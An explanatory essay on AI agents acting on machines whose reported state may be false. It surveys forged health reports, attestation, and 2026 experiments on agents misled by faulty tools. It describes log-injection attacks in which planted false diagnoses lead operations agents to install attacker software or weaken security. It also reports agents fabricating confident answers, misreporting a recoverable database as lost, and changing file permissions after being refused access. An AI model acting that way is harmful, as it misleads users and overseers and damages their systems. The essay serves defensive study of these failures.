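# Acting safely on systems whose reported state cannot be trusted

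## Why can a machine's report about itself be false?

System administrators do much of their work over a network, on machines they cannot see. They might restart a web server in another country, patch four hundred laptops or delete an old copy of a database. AI agents now do some of this work. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) uses Anthropic's definition of an agent as a model using tools in a loop. The model issues a command, reads the text that comes back, and chooses its next command based on that text. If the text is false, the model chooses its next command based on false information, and that command may be irreversible.

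A machine's actual state is the condition it is in. Its reported state is its output, such as log lines, status replies, metrics and the results of commands. The agent's belief is the picture of the machine that the agent acts on, whether that picture is in a person's head, a program's variables or the text a language model has read so far.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a controller, human or automatic, that acts on an internal model of a process and corrects the model from feedback. Accidents can happen when the model doesn't match the process, and "incorrect, missing, or delayed" feedback can cause that mismatch. Leveson's main case is the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots forming inside it. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature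 was rising, thought the start-up was going too slowly, and added heat.

### Stale, mistaken and forged reports

A report that was true when it was made can become false without any part of the system malfunctioning. Suppose a dashboard checks each server's status every five minutes and shows the last result in between. A server that was healthy at the 10:00 check but ran out of disk space at 10:01 still appears healthy at 10:04, and an agent that reads the cached status then will send it more files.

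A mistaken report is wrong from the start, though nobody meant to deceive. The best-known example is from the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened when the pressure rose, then failed to close when it fell. The indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A separate gauge also misled them into thinking that the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged.

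Three Mile Island had installed that light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. IChemE, the professional institution for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a command to close is not an adequate proxy. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, later required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. The same fault is just as easy to build into software, for example in a management interface that returns "stopped" as soon as it has passed on the command to stop.

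A machine's report can be false because someone has forged it. The standard example is network access control (NAC), which many organisations use to keep infected computers off their networks. When a laptop connects, a program on it gathers facts about its health, such as the patch level and the age of the virus database, and sends them to a server. The server compares them with a policy and admits the laptop or shuts it out. Because the facts come from the laptop being checked, an infected laptop can send false ones. Hanna (2007), in *Preventing NAC Attacks*, calls this the "lying endpoint problem", an endpoint being any device that connects to the network.

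Malware can forge a machine's health report by altering either the program that compiles it or the information that program receives. A rootkit, a kind of malware that embeds itself in the operating system, typically hides its own files from every other program on the machine, so an untampered health checker finds nothing and reports a clean disk. SC Media's *Solving the lying endpoint problem* notes that ordinary malware generally could not forge these reports and that rootkits were mainly responsible.

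Hanna considers two remedies and finds both inadequate. An administrator can start the machine from a disc known to be good and scan it while the rootkit is inactive, but this is impractical to do regularly on every machine, and it misses an infection in the firmware, which loads before the disc does. Or the network can watch for bad behaviour after admitting the machine, but this detects infections late and misses malware that quietly records keystrokes. Standards writers have sometimes set the problem aside on purpose. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, Haynes concedes that the proposed scheme does not attempt to solve the lying-endpoint problem, and adds that the same is true of most available solutions.

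### Four levels of adversary

How much to distrust a report depends on who might be interfering with it. The cases that matter for remote management fall into four levels, ordered from the least powerful interferer to the most powerful.

1. Honest faults only. There is no attacker. Reports may be stale or mistaken, but nobody has chosen the errors to mislead.
2. An outside writer. The attacker cannot run software on the machine but can put text where the agent will read it, for instance by sending a web request that the server copies into its log.
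3. An operating-system attacker. The attacker controls the operating system and hence every log, status reply and command output that the machine produces.
4. A physical attacker. The attacker can open the case, tap the wiring and replace parts.

When an outside writer is the cause, the machine itself may be working perfectly. The log accurately records a request that arrived, but the request contains a trap. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI agents are especially exposed to this, because to be useful they must read sources that adversaries can write to, and because a language model has no reliable way to mark some of its input as mere data.

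Research on secure hardware mostly concerns attackers who control the operating system, and it usually states its limits. *TrustMee* (2026), which deals with evidence about a machine's software, assumes that the attacker can control the network and run any program in the examined machine's workload environment, but that nobody can make the hardware's evidence mechanism sign a false statement. *PARseL* (2023) divides physical attackers into those who swap a memory card or use a debugging port and those who probe the chip itself. It does not aim to stop either group, though it could handle the first with suitable hardware, and it relies on physical security to stop the second. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that a claim such as "secure against a compromised machine" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of attacker.

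### Why more questions do not help

An agent that doubts a machine's report can query the machine in several ways and check whether the answers contradict each other. This often works against accidental faults, but there is a simple argument that it cannot work against a capable attacker.

Suppose the agent faces one of two machines. The first is healthy and reports its state accurately. An attacker controls the second and has made it answer every query exactly as the healthy one would. The attacker can do this by running a clean copy of the original software to find the right answers, or by forwarding the queries to another machine that is clean and presenting its answers as local ones. *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis* (Salowey and Hanna, 2012) describes such a forwarding attack on network access control.

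The agent has seen nothing at the start, so its first query is the same whether the machine is healthy or compromised. By assumption, the two replies match. The agent has then read the same text in both cases, so its second query is the same, as is the second reply, and so on for as long as the agent continues. It therefore ends with the same transcript in both cases. If *T* is the transcript and *f* is the rule the agent uses to turn transcripts into actions, then *T*(healthy) = *T*(compromised), so *f*(*T*(healthy)) = *f*(*T*(compromised)). If the right action for the healthy machine is a disaster on the compromised one, the rule gets at least one of them wrong.

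Letting the agent choose at random does not help. The same argument applies for any fixed sequence of coin tosses, so the agent takes each action with the same probability on both machines. A more capable model does not help either, because the argument does not depend on how good the agent's rule is.

Computer scientists call this an indistinguishability argument. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes it as the main tool for proving what networks of computers cannot do. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) states that a process must produce the same output for histories it cannot distinguish, even when they call for different behaviour.

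A defender can attack one premise of the argument, that the compromised machine can answer as the healthy one would. To make that premise false, the defender needs something the machine cannot fake.

One candidate is a protected key, and understanding how it works requires three terms from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct other data that matches it. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key. Only a holder of the secret key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A nonce is a number used once, which the questioner sends as a challenge so that an old answer will not be valid.

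Each piece is useless alone. A compromised machine can store the hash of the healthy software and send it on request. A signed hash stops forgery, but an attacker can record one from last week, when the machine was clean, and replay it. *TRACES* (2024) sets out the combination in four steps:

1. The questioner sends a fresh challenge.
2. A trusted component on the machine computes a signature, or a similar keyed code, over the program memory and the challenge together.
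3. The machine sends back the result.
4. The questioner compares it with the expected value.

The whole construction depends on keeping the secret key away from any software that an attacker might control, and this requires some help from hardware. (Measured boot, in which a machine records each piece of software before running it, builds on the same parts.)

Limits on memory and time are another candidate. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) recounts that early methods used no secret and relied on measurable side effects such as response time, on the theory that a compromised machine must do extra work to hide its state and so answers late. Unpredictable network delays make this timing unreliable, which is one reason later methods use keys.

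The last candidate is an independent observer, something outside the machine that detects the same facts by another route. What it measures has to differ between a true report and a false one. At Three Mile Island, the temperature of the pipe leading away from the valve provided a second source of evidence about the valve. Plant procedure called for closing a backup valve when that pipe passed 130°F. But the pipe had been running well above that limit for weeks before the accident, so a high reading did little to distinguish a stuck valve from the plant's usual condition.

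A digital signature can expose inconsistency. *Frugal Byzantine Computing* (2021) observes that a sender that signs two different values where the protocol allows one is provably faulty. But a signature cannot correct a mistaken report. Digitally signing the signal to the valve light at Three Mile Island would not have made the light show that the valve was open.

### The possible-states test

Another solution is to choose an action that does no harm on either machine, without needing to tell them apart. More generally, a machine's possible states are all the actual states that the evidence does not rule out, and an action is guaranteed safe only if it is safe in every one of them.

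*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is necessary too. The test follows from this result. Here, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. Suppose the agent acts without knowing that the condition holds. Then the condition fails in some situation that the agent cannot tell apart from this one. Because the agent acts on what it can see, it also acts in that situation and violates the requirement.

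Moses illustrates this with a cash machine that may pay only customers in credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and doesn't pay her. The refusal is correct, because a machine that paid her while disconnected would also pay a customer with an empty account.

What an agent knows in this sense depends on which situations count as possible. Moses points out that a lamp switch in the ON position "knows" that the lamp is shining if bulbs never burn out, but not if they sometimes do. For a remote machine, the assumed adversary level determines which situations count as possible. A fresh and direct reading may rule out many of them if the only faults are honest ones, but almost none if an attacker controls the operating system. If the assumed level is too low, the actual state may lie outside the set that the agent has checked, in which case passing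 the test guarantees nothing.

A company might keep its customer records on two servers, A and B. The primary accepts new records, and the replica copies them a few seconds later and takes over if the primary fails. An agent has instructions to save money by deleting the replica, and a status page, last refreshed a minute ago, lists B as the replica. At least three states fit this evidence. A may be the primary and working properly. A may have failed within the past minute, making B the primary. Or A may be the primary but have a damaged disk, so that B holds the only good copy.

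| Action | A is primary and sound | B has just become primary | A is primary but damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete B | Nothing lost | Newest records lost | Only good copy lost |
| Switch B off and keep its disk | Nothing lost | Service stops, records survive | Records survive |
| Leave B alone | Company pays for B | Company pays for B | Company pays for B |

If "safe" means that no customer record disappears, deletion is unsafe and the other two actions are safe. The third column also shows that "B is not the primary" was the wrong condition to check. Deletion is safe only if a sound copy of every record exists somewhere else.

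The agent can try to shrink the set of possible states or change the action. If only honest faults are possible, asking B for its role rules out the middle column, at least for the moment when B replies. If an attacker controls B's operating system, B's reply rules out nothing, and the agent needs another source of evidence, such as a third machine that records every change of primary. Alternatively, the agent can switch B off and keep the disk without having to determine B's state. It should send the shutdown request to the hosting provider rather than to B, because a compromised B can acknowledge the command and keep running.

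Leaving B alone is harmless in this example, but waiting can cause harm in other cases, such as when a disk is filling up. Waiting therefore has to pass the same test as any other action.

Few companies would insist on certainty before every deletion. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) shows what the test requires when a small risk is acceptable. Suppose a condition must hold with probability at least *p* when the agent acts. Then, with probability at least *p′*, the agent's degree of belief in the condition when it acts must be at least *p′*, where *p′* = 1 − √(1 − *p*). If the company tolerates one wrongful deletion in ten thousand, then *p* = 0.9999 and *p′* = 0.99, so in at least 99% of its deletions the agent must be at least 99% sure that deletion is harmless.

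For accidental faults, those degrees of belief can come from records of how often primaries fail and how long status pages lag. Attacks have no such failure rate, because an attacker can wait until the status page is wrong or make it wrong.

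## How do AI agents behave when their tools return false results?

In July 2025 Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, treated a failed command as successful and overwrote all but one of a user's files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. The user, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, described the incident in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, published under the name anuraag2601.

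According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from the inside, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent moved the files as if the folder existed. When the destination of a move does not exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before it.

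The agent later wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently", but this is a guess made after the fact and weak evidence of what the command actually returned. The mistake is clear without it. After the command, the folder might still not have existed. In that case, moving one file would do no lasting harm, but moving a second would destroy the first. Nobody was forging the system's output, so listing the parent folder would have shown whether the folder existed.

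In 2026, several research groups corrupted tool results on purpose to measure how often agents make this kind of mistake, which a single incident cannot show.

### Partial data and silent ingestion

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents a real file system with working permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of their 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if a tool fails. The experimenters then triggered one of nine faults. Seven produce a visible error: a timeout, a refused permission, a missing file, a network failure, a demand for a login, a locked database or a script that exits with an error code. The other two return malformed or truncated data with no error. Timeouts, network failures and locked databases clear on half of all retries, and the other faults never clear.

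Four models completed 2,100 runs with a fault. Kaynar and colleagues call a wrong answer stated as fact a fabrication. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, reached the right answer in 18.9% of its runs and fabricated one in 25.9%. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 33.0% and fabricated in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 62.9% and fabricated in 19.0%, and DeepSeek-V4 was right in 67.6% and fabricated in 5.5%. In the remaining runs, the agent admitted that it could not get the data or gave no result. Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many confident false answers.

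The results for six of the faults, pooled over the four models, show how much depends on what the tool returns:

| Fault | Correct | Confident false answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cut short | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
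| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, the tool's output contained nothing for the fault to degrade.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explains 6% of the variation in false answers and the model explains 4% (a ratio of 1.6 before rounding), so most of the variation comes from something else.

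One proposed mechanism is silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. The rival explanation is that agents invent answers under pressure after they run out of retries. On faults that never clear, agents that retried a failing call at least three times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. This seems to rule out the rival explanation, but truncated data does not register as a failing call, so those runs fall into the low-retry group almost by definition and would raise its rate whatever the mechanism.

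A second experiment, by Kaynar and colleagues, gives better evidence because it kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure fixed and changed only the content of the reply. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, but Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents reused a bad value in a later call in 42.2% of cases after a silent failure (55.9% for GPT-5.4) and in none after an explicit error.

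Removing the reasoning that models write before each action raised the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers unchanged. Reasoning seems to give an agent some chance of spotting bad data. An instruction never to invent values reduced the overall rate of false answers to 13.7%, but when data was cut short the rate went from 38% to 40%, because the instruction doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything missing.

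Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitors the run and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, an ordinary program checks that the answer's main figures appear in the tools' output and recomputes totals from the retrieved rows. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

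When data was cut short, however, the monitor helped little, lowering the rate of false answers from 38.3% to 32.1%. The code checks alone didn't help. The monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs, because no error had appeared and a total computed from half the rows agrees with the half the agent received. Checking an answer against a false report can show whether the agent copied the report correctly, but can't reveal that the report is false.

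### Misleading feedback compared with none

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a faulty tool would do better with no tool at all. They kept the agent's prompt, available actions and step limit the same and varied only what a tool call returned: true evidence, misleading evidence or nothing useful.

The main task is HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Answers are scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true, and the score is the percentage of correct verdicts.

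| Task and model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Misleading evidence was worse than none in every case. GPT-4o could answer about half the questions from memory, but almost none when every search returned the wrong page. The misleading pages in the table were often clearly off topic, but Qwen2.5-7B also did badly with pages on a closely related subject, scoring only 9.5. In a small trial, corrupting the calculator cut the same model's accuracy on school mathematics from 83% to 14%, compared with 52% when it had no working calculator.

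These models are old, and two of the three are small. The order of the columns may well be the same for newer models, but only testing would show whether a model from late 2026 also drops from 52.7 to 2.8.

The damage depended on whether the false evidence continued. When only the first search was misleading and later ones returned true pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. For an administrator, the difference is between a brief glitch, from which an agent can recover, and a machine whose every reply is wrong.

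Zhang and colleagues tested two simple fixes at several rates of corrupted tool results. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised its score by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The other fix retrieved two results for each query and withheld both if they shared too few words. With Qwen2.5-7B, this filter blocked every corrupted result, but the score rose by at most 5.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by up to 4.8 points.

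Even a perfect filter can help less than expected, because after rejecting bad evidence the agent falls back on whatever it had before. When 70% of results were corrupt, filtering raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 50 percentage points on questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by about 5 points on the others. Zhang and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the effect did not consistently reach the significance level they had set in advance.

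The filter would do worse on a compromised machine than it did in this experiment, for two reasons. The experiment drew corrupt results at random, so two of them seldom agreed, whereas an attacker can return the same false result twice. Also, a language model may know from training who directed a film, but it usually has no such knowledge to fall back on when the question is about a machine's current state, such as how full a disk is.

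### False content and false trails

An attacker who controls a tool can also waste an agent's time without deceiving it. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two strategies in more than 11,000 runs on five agents.

In the breadth attack, the agent uses ten retrieved passages to judge whether a claim is true, and the attacker has planted falsehoods in one, three or five of them. Without an attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. One false passage raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%, so an attacker gains little by poisoning five passages rather than three. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often than formal ones full of citations or informal ones that read like rumours, and most machine output is already in a neutral style.

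In the depth attack, the agent follows references through a collection of real scientific papers, into which the attacker has inserted fake papers that cite one another in a ring. An agent that enters the ring can use up its ten tool calls there, even if it believes nothing in the fake papers. A comparable trap on a company's servers might be a set of status pages that keep referring an agent to one another while a disk fills up.

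Zhan and colleagues report that resisting one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. A plausible explanation is that a sceptical agent may follow more references to check a doubtful passage, and each extra reference could lead it into a ring. An agent that relies on the passages it already has avoids the ring but accepts the falsehoods.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, that these are separate skills. Of the five original agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on both tests, giving wrong verdicts 36.2% of the time at the highest level of poisoning and entering a ring in 25.3% of runs. Qwen2.5-72B had the worst rate on each, at 76.2% and 96.1%. Llama-3-70B seemed to fit the trade-off, with 55.3% wrong verdicts and only 5.6% of runs in a ring. But it followed references in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it was trapped in 7 of those 8. Knowing what made one attack succeed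 also barely helped predict whether the other would.

Since the original models date from 2024, Zhan and colleagues repeated both tests on five newer ones. The average rate of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4% to 42.5%, but agents still entered a ring in 72.7% of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fewer wrong verdicts (26.3%) than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but entered rings more than twice as often (58.0%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had often avoided the rings by not following references, and when it did follow them, it was trapped 50.9% of the time, so the difference isn't clear evidence of a trade-off between the two tests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also left the rings sooner, spending under a fifth of their steps on fake papers.

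### Do stronger models remove the problem?

False tool results mislead stronger models less often on most tests, but no model tested so far avoids these errors entirely. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted web searches, summaries from a second AI model and the output of a program that runs code. Across 14 models, agents repeated a plausible false search result in 68.0% of cases. Larger models generally repeated false results less often, though not with every tool.

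An agent should normally defer to a search result about something it does not know, so a more informative measure is how often a false result replaces an answer that the model gets right unaided. For search, this happened 56.4% of the time on average. In a smaller search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, Yang and colleagues found rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. In some runs of the main test, the model's reasoning contained the correct value, but the model still gave the user the false one without a warning.

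*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared two Claude models on 31 mathematics problems, falsifying at most one tool result per run. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 81.5% for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Making the agent reconsider before its final answer restored both models to 100%. An optional checking tool helped little, mainly because the agents seldom used it. The recovery was complete partly because the problems were easy enough to solve without tools and a repeated call returned the true value.

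Agents also neglect evidence they can already access. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents received false tool results while the correct figures remained in a table they could read. Their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

The newest models in any of these experiments are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and stronger ones are already in use. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faulty catalogue reported success but returned the same wrong count every time, for instance by ignoring the last condition. Sol gave a wrong answer in 89.4% of runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. The average for seven openly available models was 74.0%.

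Real services also have silent faults. Dip and colleagues found them in 11 of 15 public research databases. One of these, ChEMBL, ignored a misnamed filter in a query and returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. On nine of the databases, with one filter name wrong in the documentation, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 57.8% of runs and the open models in 89.8%. The more capable models did better there, but Sol's poor result on the catalogue shows that capability does not reliably help.

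A single wrong count contains no sign that it is wrong, so Dip and colleagues had the harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls, send extra queries and compare the counts. The number of tumour samples that passed quality control and the number that did not must add up to the total number of tumour samples. If they don't, the catalogue has not answered the question properly. If the catalogue returns false but consistent counts, they still add up and the check detects nothing, as one would expect from the indistinguishability argument.

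The models differed more clearly in how they responded to a failed check. When told of the failure, Sol gave wrong answers in only 11.3% of faulted runs, compared with 53.9% for Terra and 63.2% for Luna. The open models stayed at 70.1%. Once the harness withheld the suspect count and refused any unverified one, the rate fell to 1.7% for the open models and 0.5% for the GPT-5.6 models. Almost all of this drop came from models answering "cannot be determined". Dip and colleagues later devised six kinds of fault, some of which keep the sums consistent. On these, the harness alone reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% of tasks to 24.5%.

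Newer models handle visible failures better. In one case, *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed the tool for reading a financial-aid application. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash used other tools and presented the result as if it came from the application. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to substitute another source.

Training models to distrust every tool would bring back a different error. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 mathematics cases and found that the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers. In over half of those conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers almost disappeared, but accuracy with a healthy catalogue fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

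### Answering a question and changing a machine

Nearly all these experiments grade the agent's answer. Kaynar and colleagues' agents could write files, but the judge graded only their final reports. A person can discard a wrong answer but may not learn of a wrong command until after it has done damage.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes tasks built around this difference. The reply to an operation can leave the agent unsure whether the change took place. The scorer can then check whether the agent finished the job, made the change twice, and gave a true report. Repeating an action is a real hazard. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice, the agent repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

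*From Evidence to Action* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An agent must establish that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it as one. One that pays without checking fails, even if the refund turns out to be due. Moses's cash machine must likewise establish that a customer is in credit before it pays.

Agents can also report changes that they have not made correctly. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested four models on computer-aided design, where the agent edits the digital design of a physical part. Agents given a single attempt declared the job done in 153 of 156 runs, and 22 runs ended in a silent failure. With enforced checking, there were 5 silent failures. When the experimenters kept the same feedback but relaxed the rule for declaring completion, the number rose to 14, which suggests that requiring agents to check their work helped, as well as giving them the means to do so.

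An agent can form a false belief about a machine even when no tool has returned a false result. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the model had tried to redefine HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder itself by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access without a sandbox. A year after Gupta lost his files, a newer model had made a similar error by acting on a location it had not confirmed.

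The user, in turn, depends on what the agent reports. In another incident in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit told its user, Jason Lemkin, that it had destroyed every version of a database and that a rollback was impossible. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes Lemkin as saying he later discovered that the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

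A successful recovery can still be the wrong outcome on a live system. In one variation, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file after the machine refused access, and DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. That is a clear improvement in a sandbox, but on a company's server somebody may have set those permissions to keep the agent out.

Refusing to answer is also simpler than stopping partway through a task. An agent that cannot determine a count can say so without changing the catalogue, but one that loses confidence and stops halfway through a database upgrade may leave some records in the old format and some in the new, so that neither version of the software can read them all.

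## Can an outsider steer an agent by writing into its logs?

Anyone who can use a company's website can usually put text they choose into its logs. When someone tries to log in with a username that does not exist, the server records the attempted username so that engineers can see which accounts were involved in failed logins. When someone requests a missing page, the server records the requested address and the browser's name, both supplied by the visitor's computer. Programs record the most detail when something goes wrong, so error messages tend to contain a lot of text from outside.

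Logs are one kind of telemetry, the data that people collect from a running system to monitor it. Telemetry also includes metrics, such as processor load over time, and traces, which follow a single request through the services that handle it. An operations agent is an AI agent that reads telemetry to find the cause of a fault, then proposes or carries out a repair. An alert often starts the agent, for example when a site returns too many errors in a minute.

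Attackers have long forged log entries or cut them short by sending characters that break the log's format. To steer a language model that reads the log, they may need only a false sentence in a well-formed entry.

### A false cause and a harmful repair

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily such text can mislead an operations agent. The attacker can use the public website but has no special access, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on or which inputs end up in the logs. The attacker sends requests that fail and includes a short text in them. The text gives a plausible but false explanation of the failures and recommends a matching repair that would leave the system open to attack. When the agent investigates, it finds real errors alongside the false explanation.

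Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, because the agent's task is to find a cause and a fix, and the planted text offers a shortcut to both. The agent keeps to its task but gets a fact wrong, whereas an ordinary prompt injection tells a model to drop its task and do something else.

The experiment used three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. It tested two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Flash, which adds supervision of the workflow and draws on past failures. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to induce three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controls, reverting to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. Five runs of each of the 36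 combinations gave 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the attacker's repair. Another model judged this, and a manual check of 20 runs found no misjudgements.

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make the rate 89%. Success rates varied most by application: 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. On the hotel service, outsiders could write only into traces, which recorded the web address of each request, and the address encoding garbled their text. The shop produced far more telemetry that outsiders could not write to, so the agent was less likely to come across a planted entry.

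GPT-4.1 submitted the attacker's repair in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4.1 with the Flash design submitted it in 82.2% of trials. When the same pairing inspected the applications on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

Ten standard prompt injections all failed when Pasquini and colleagues tried them in the setting that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards turned off. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini acting as a security analyst. Planted text telling the model to disregard its instructions never got it to label a malicious log entry as harmless, but text falsely attributed to an administrator did in 68% of cases.

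Prompt-injection detectors missed most of the false explanations. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%. The detectors may look for text that gives a model orders, which would explain the misses, since a wrong diagnosis reads much like an engineer's note.

Agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which was not in the planted text, and cited it to support the attacker's repair. An engineer reviewing that repair would see accurate details of the company's system and might well approve it.

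### Newer models and real products

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by now. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, ran a related test on eight models, some of them newer. Shah planted commands in realistic cloud logs and error reports, often presenting them as the company's standard fix, and gave each model five attempts at each of 32 planted texts. The agents' instructions allowed them to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted their commands, so nothing actually ran. Six of the models show the spread:

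| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but the planted text still seems to have affected it. It issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of runs with planted text and in none with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with planted text, which is a problem even without an attacker. These figures are rough because Shah classified commands by pattern matching and ran only 50 trials per model on harmless logs.

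Telling the agents to report their findings without executing fixes cut the planted command's success rate to 1.9% or less for every model except Llama. This instruction also rules out automatic repair, and the agent's report could still contain a false diagnosis.

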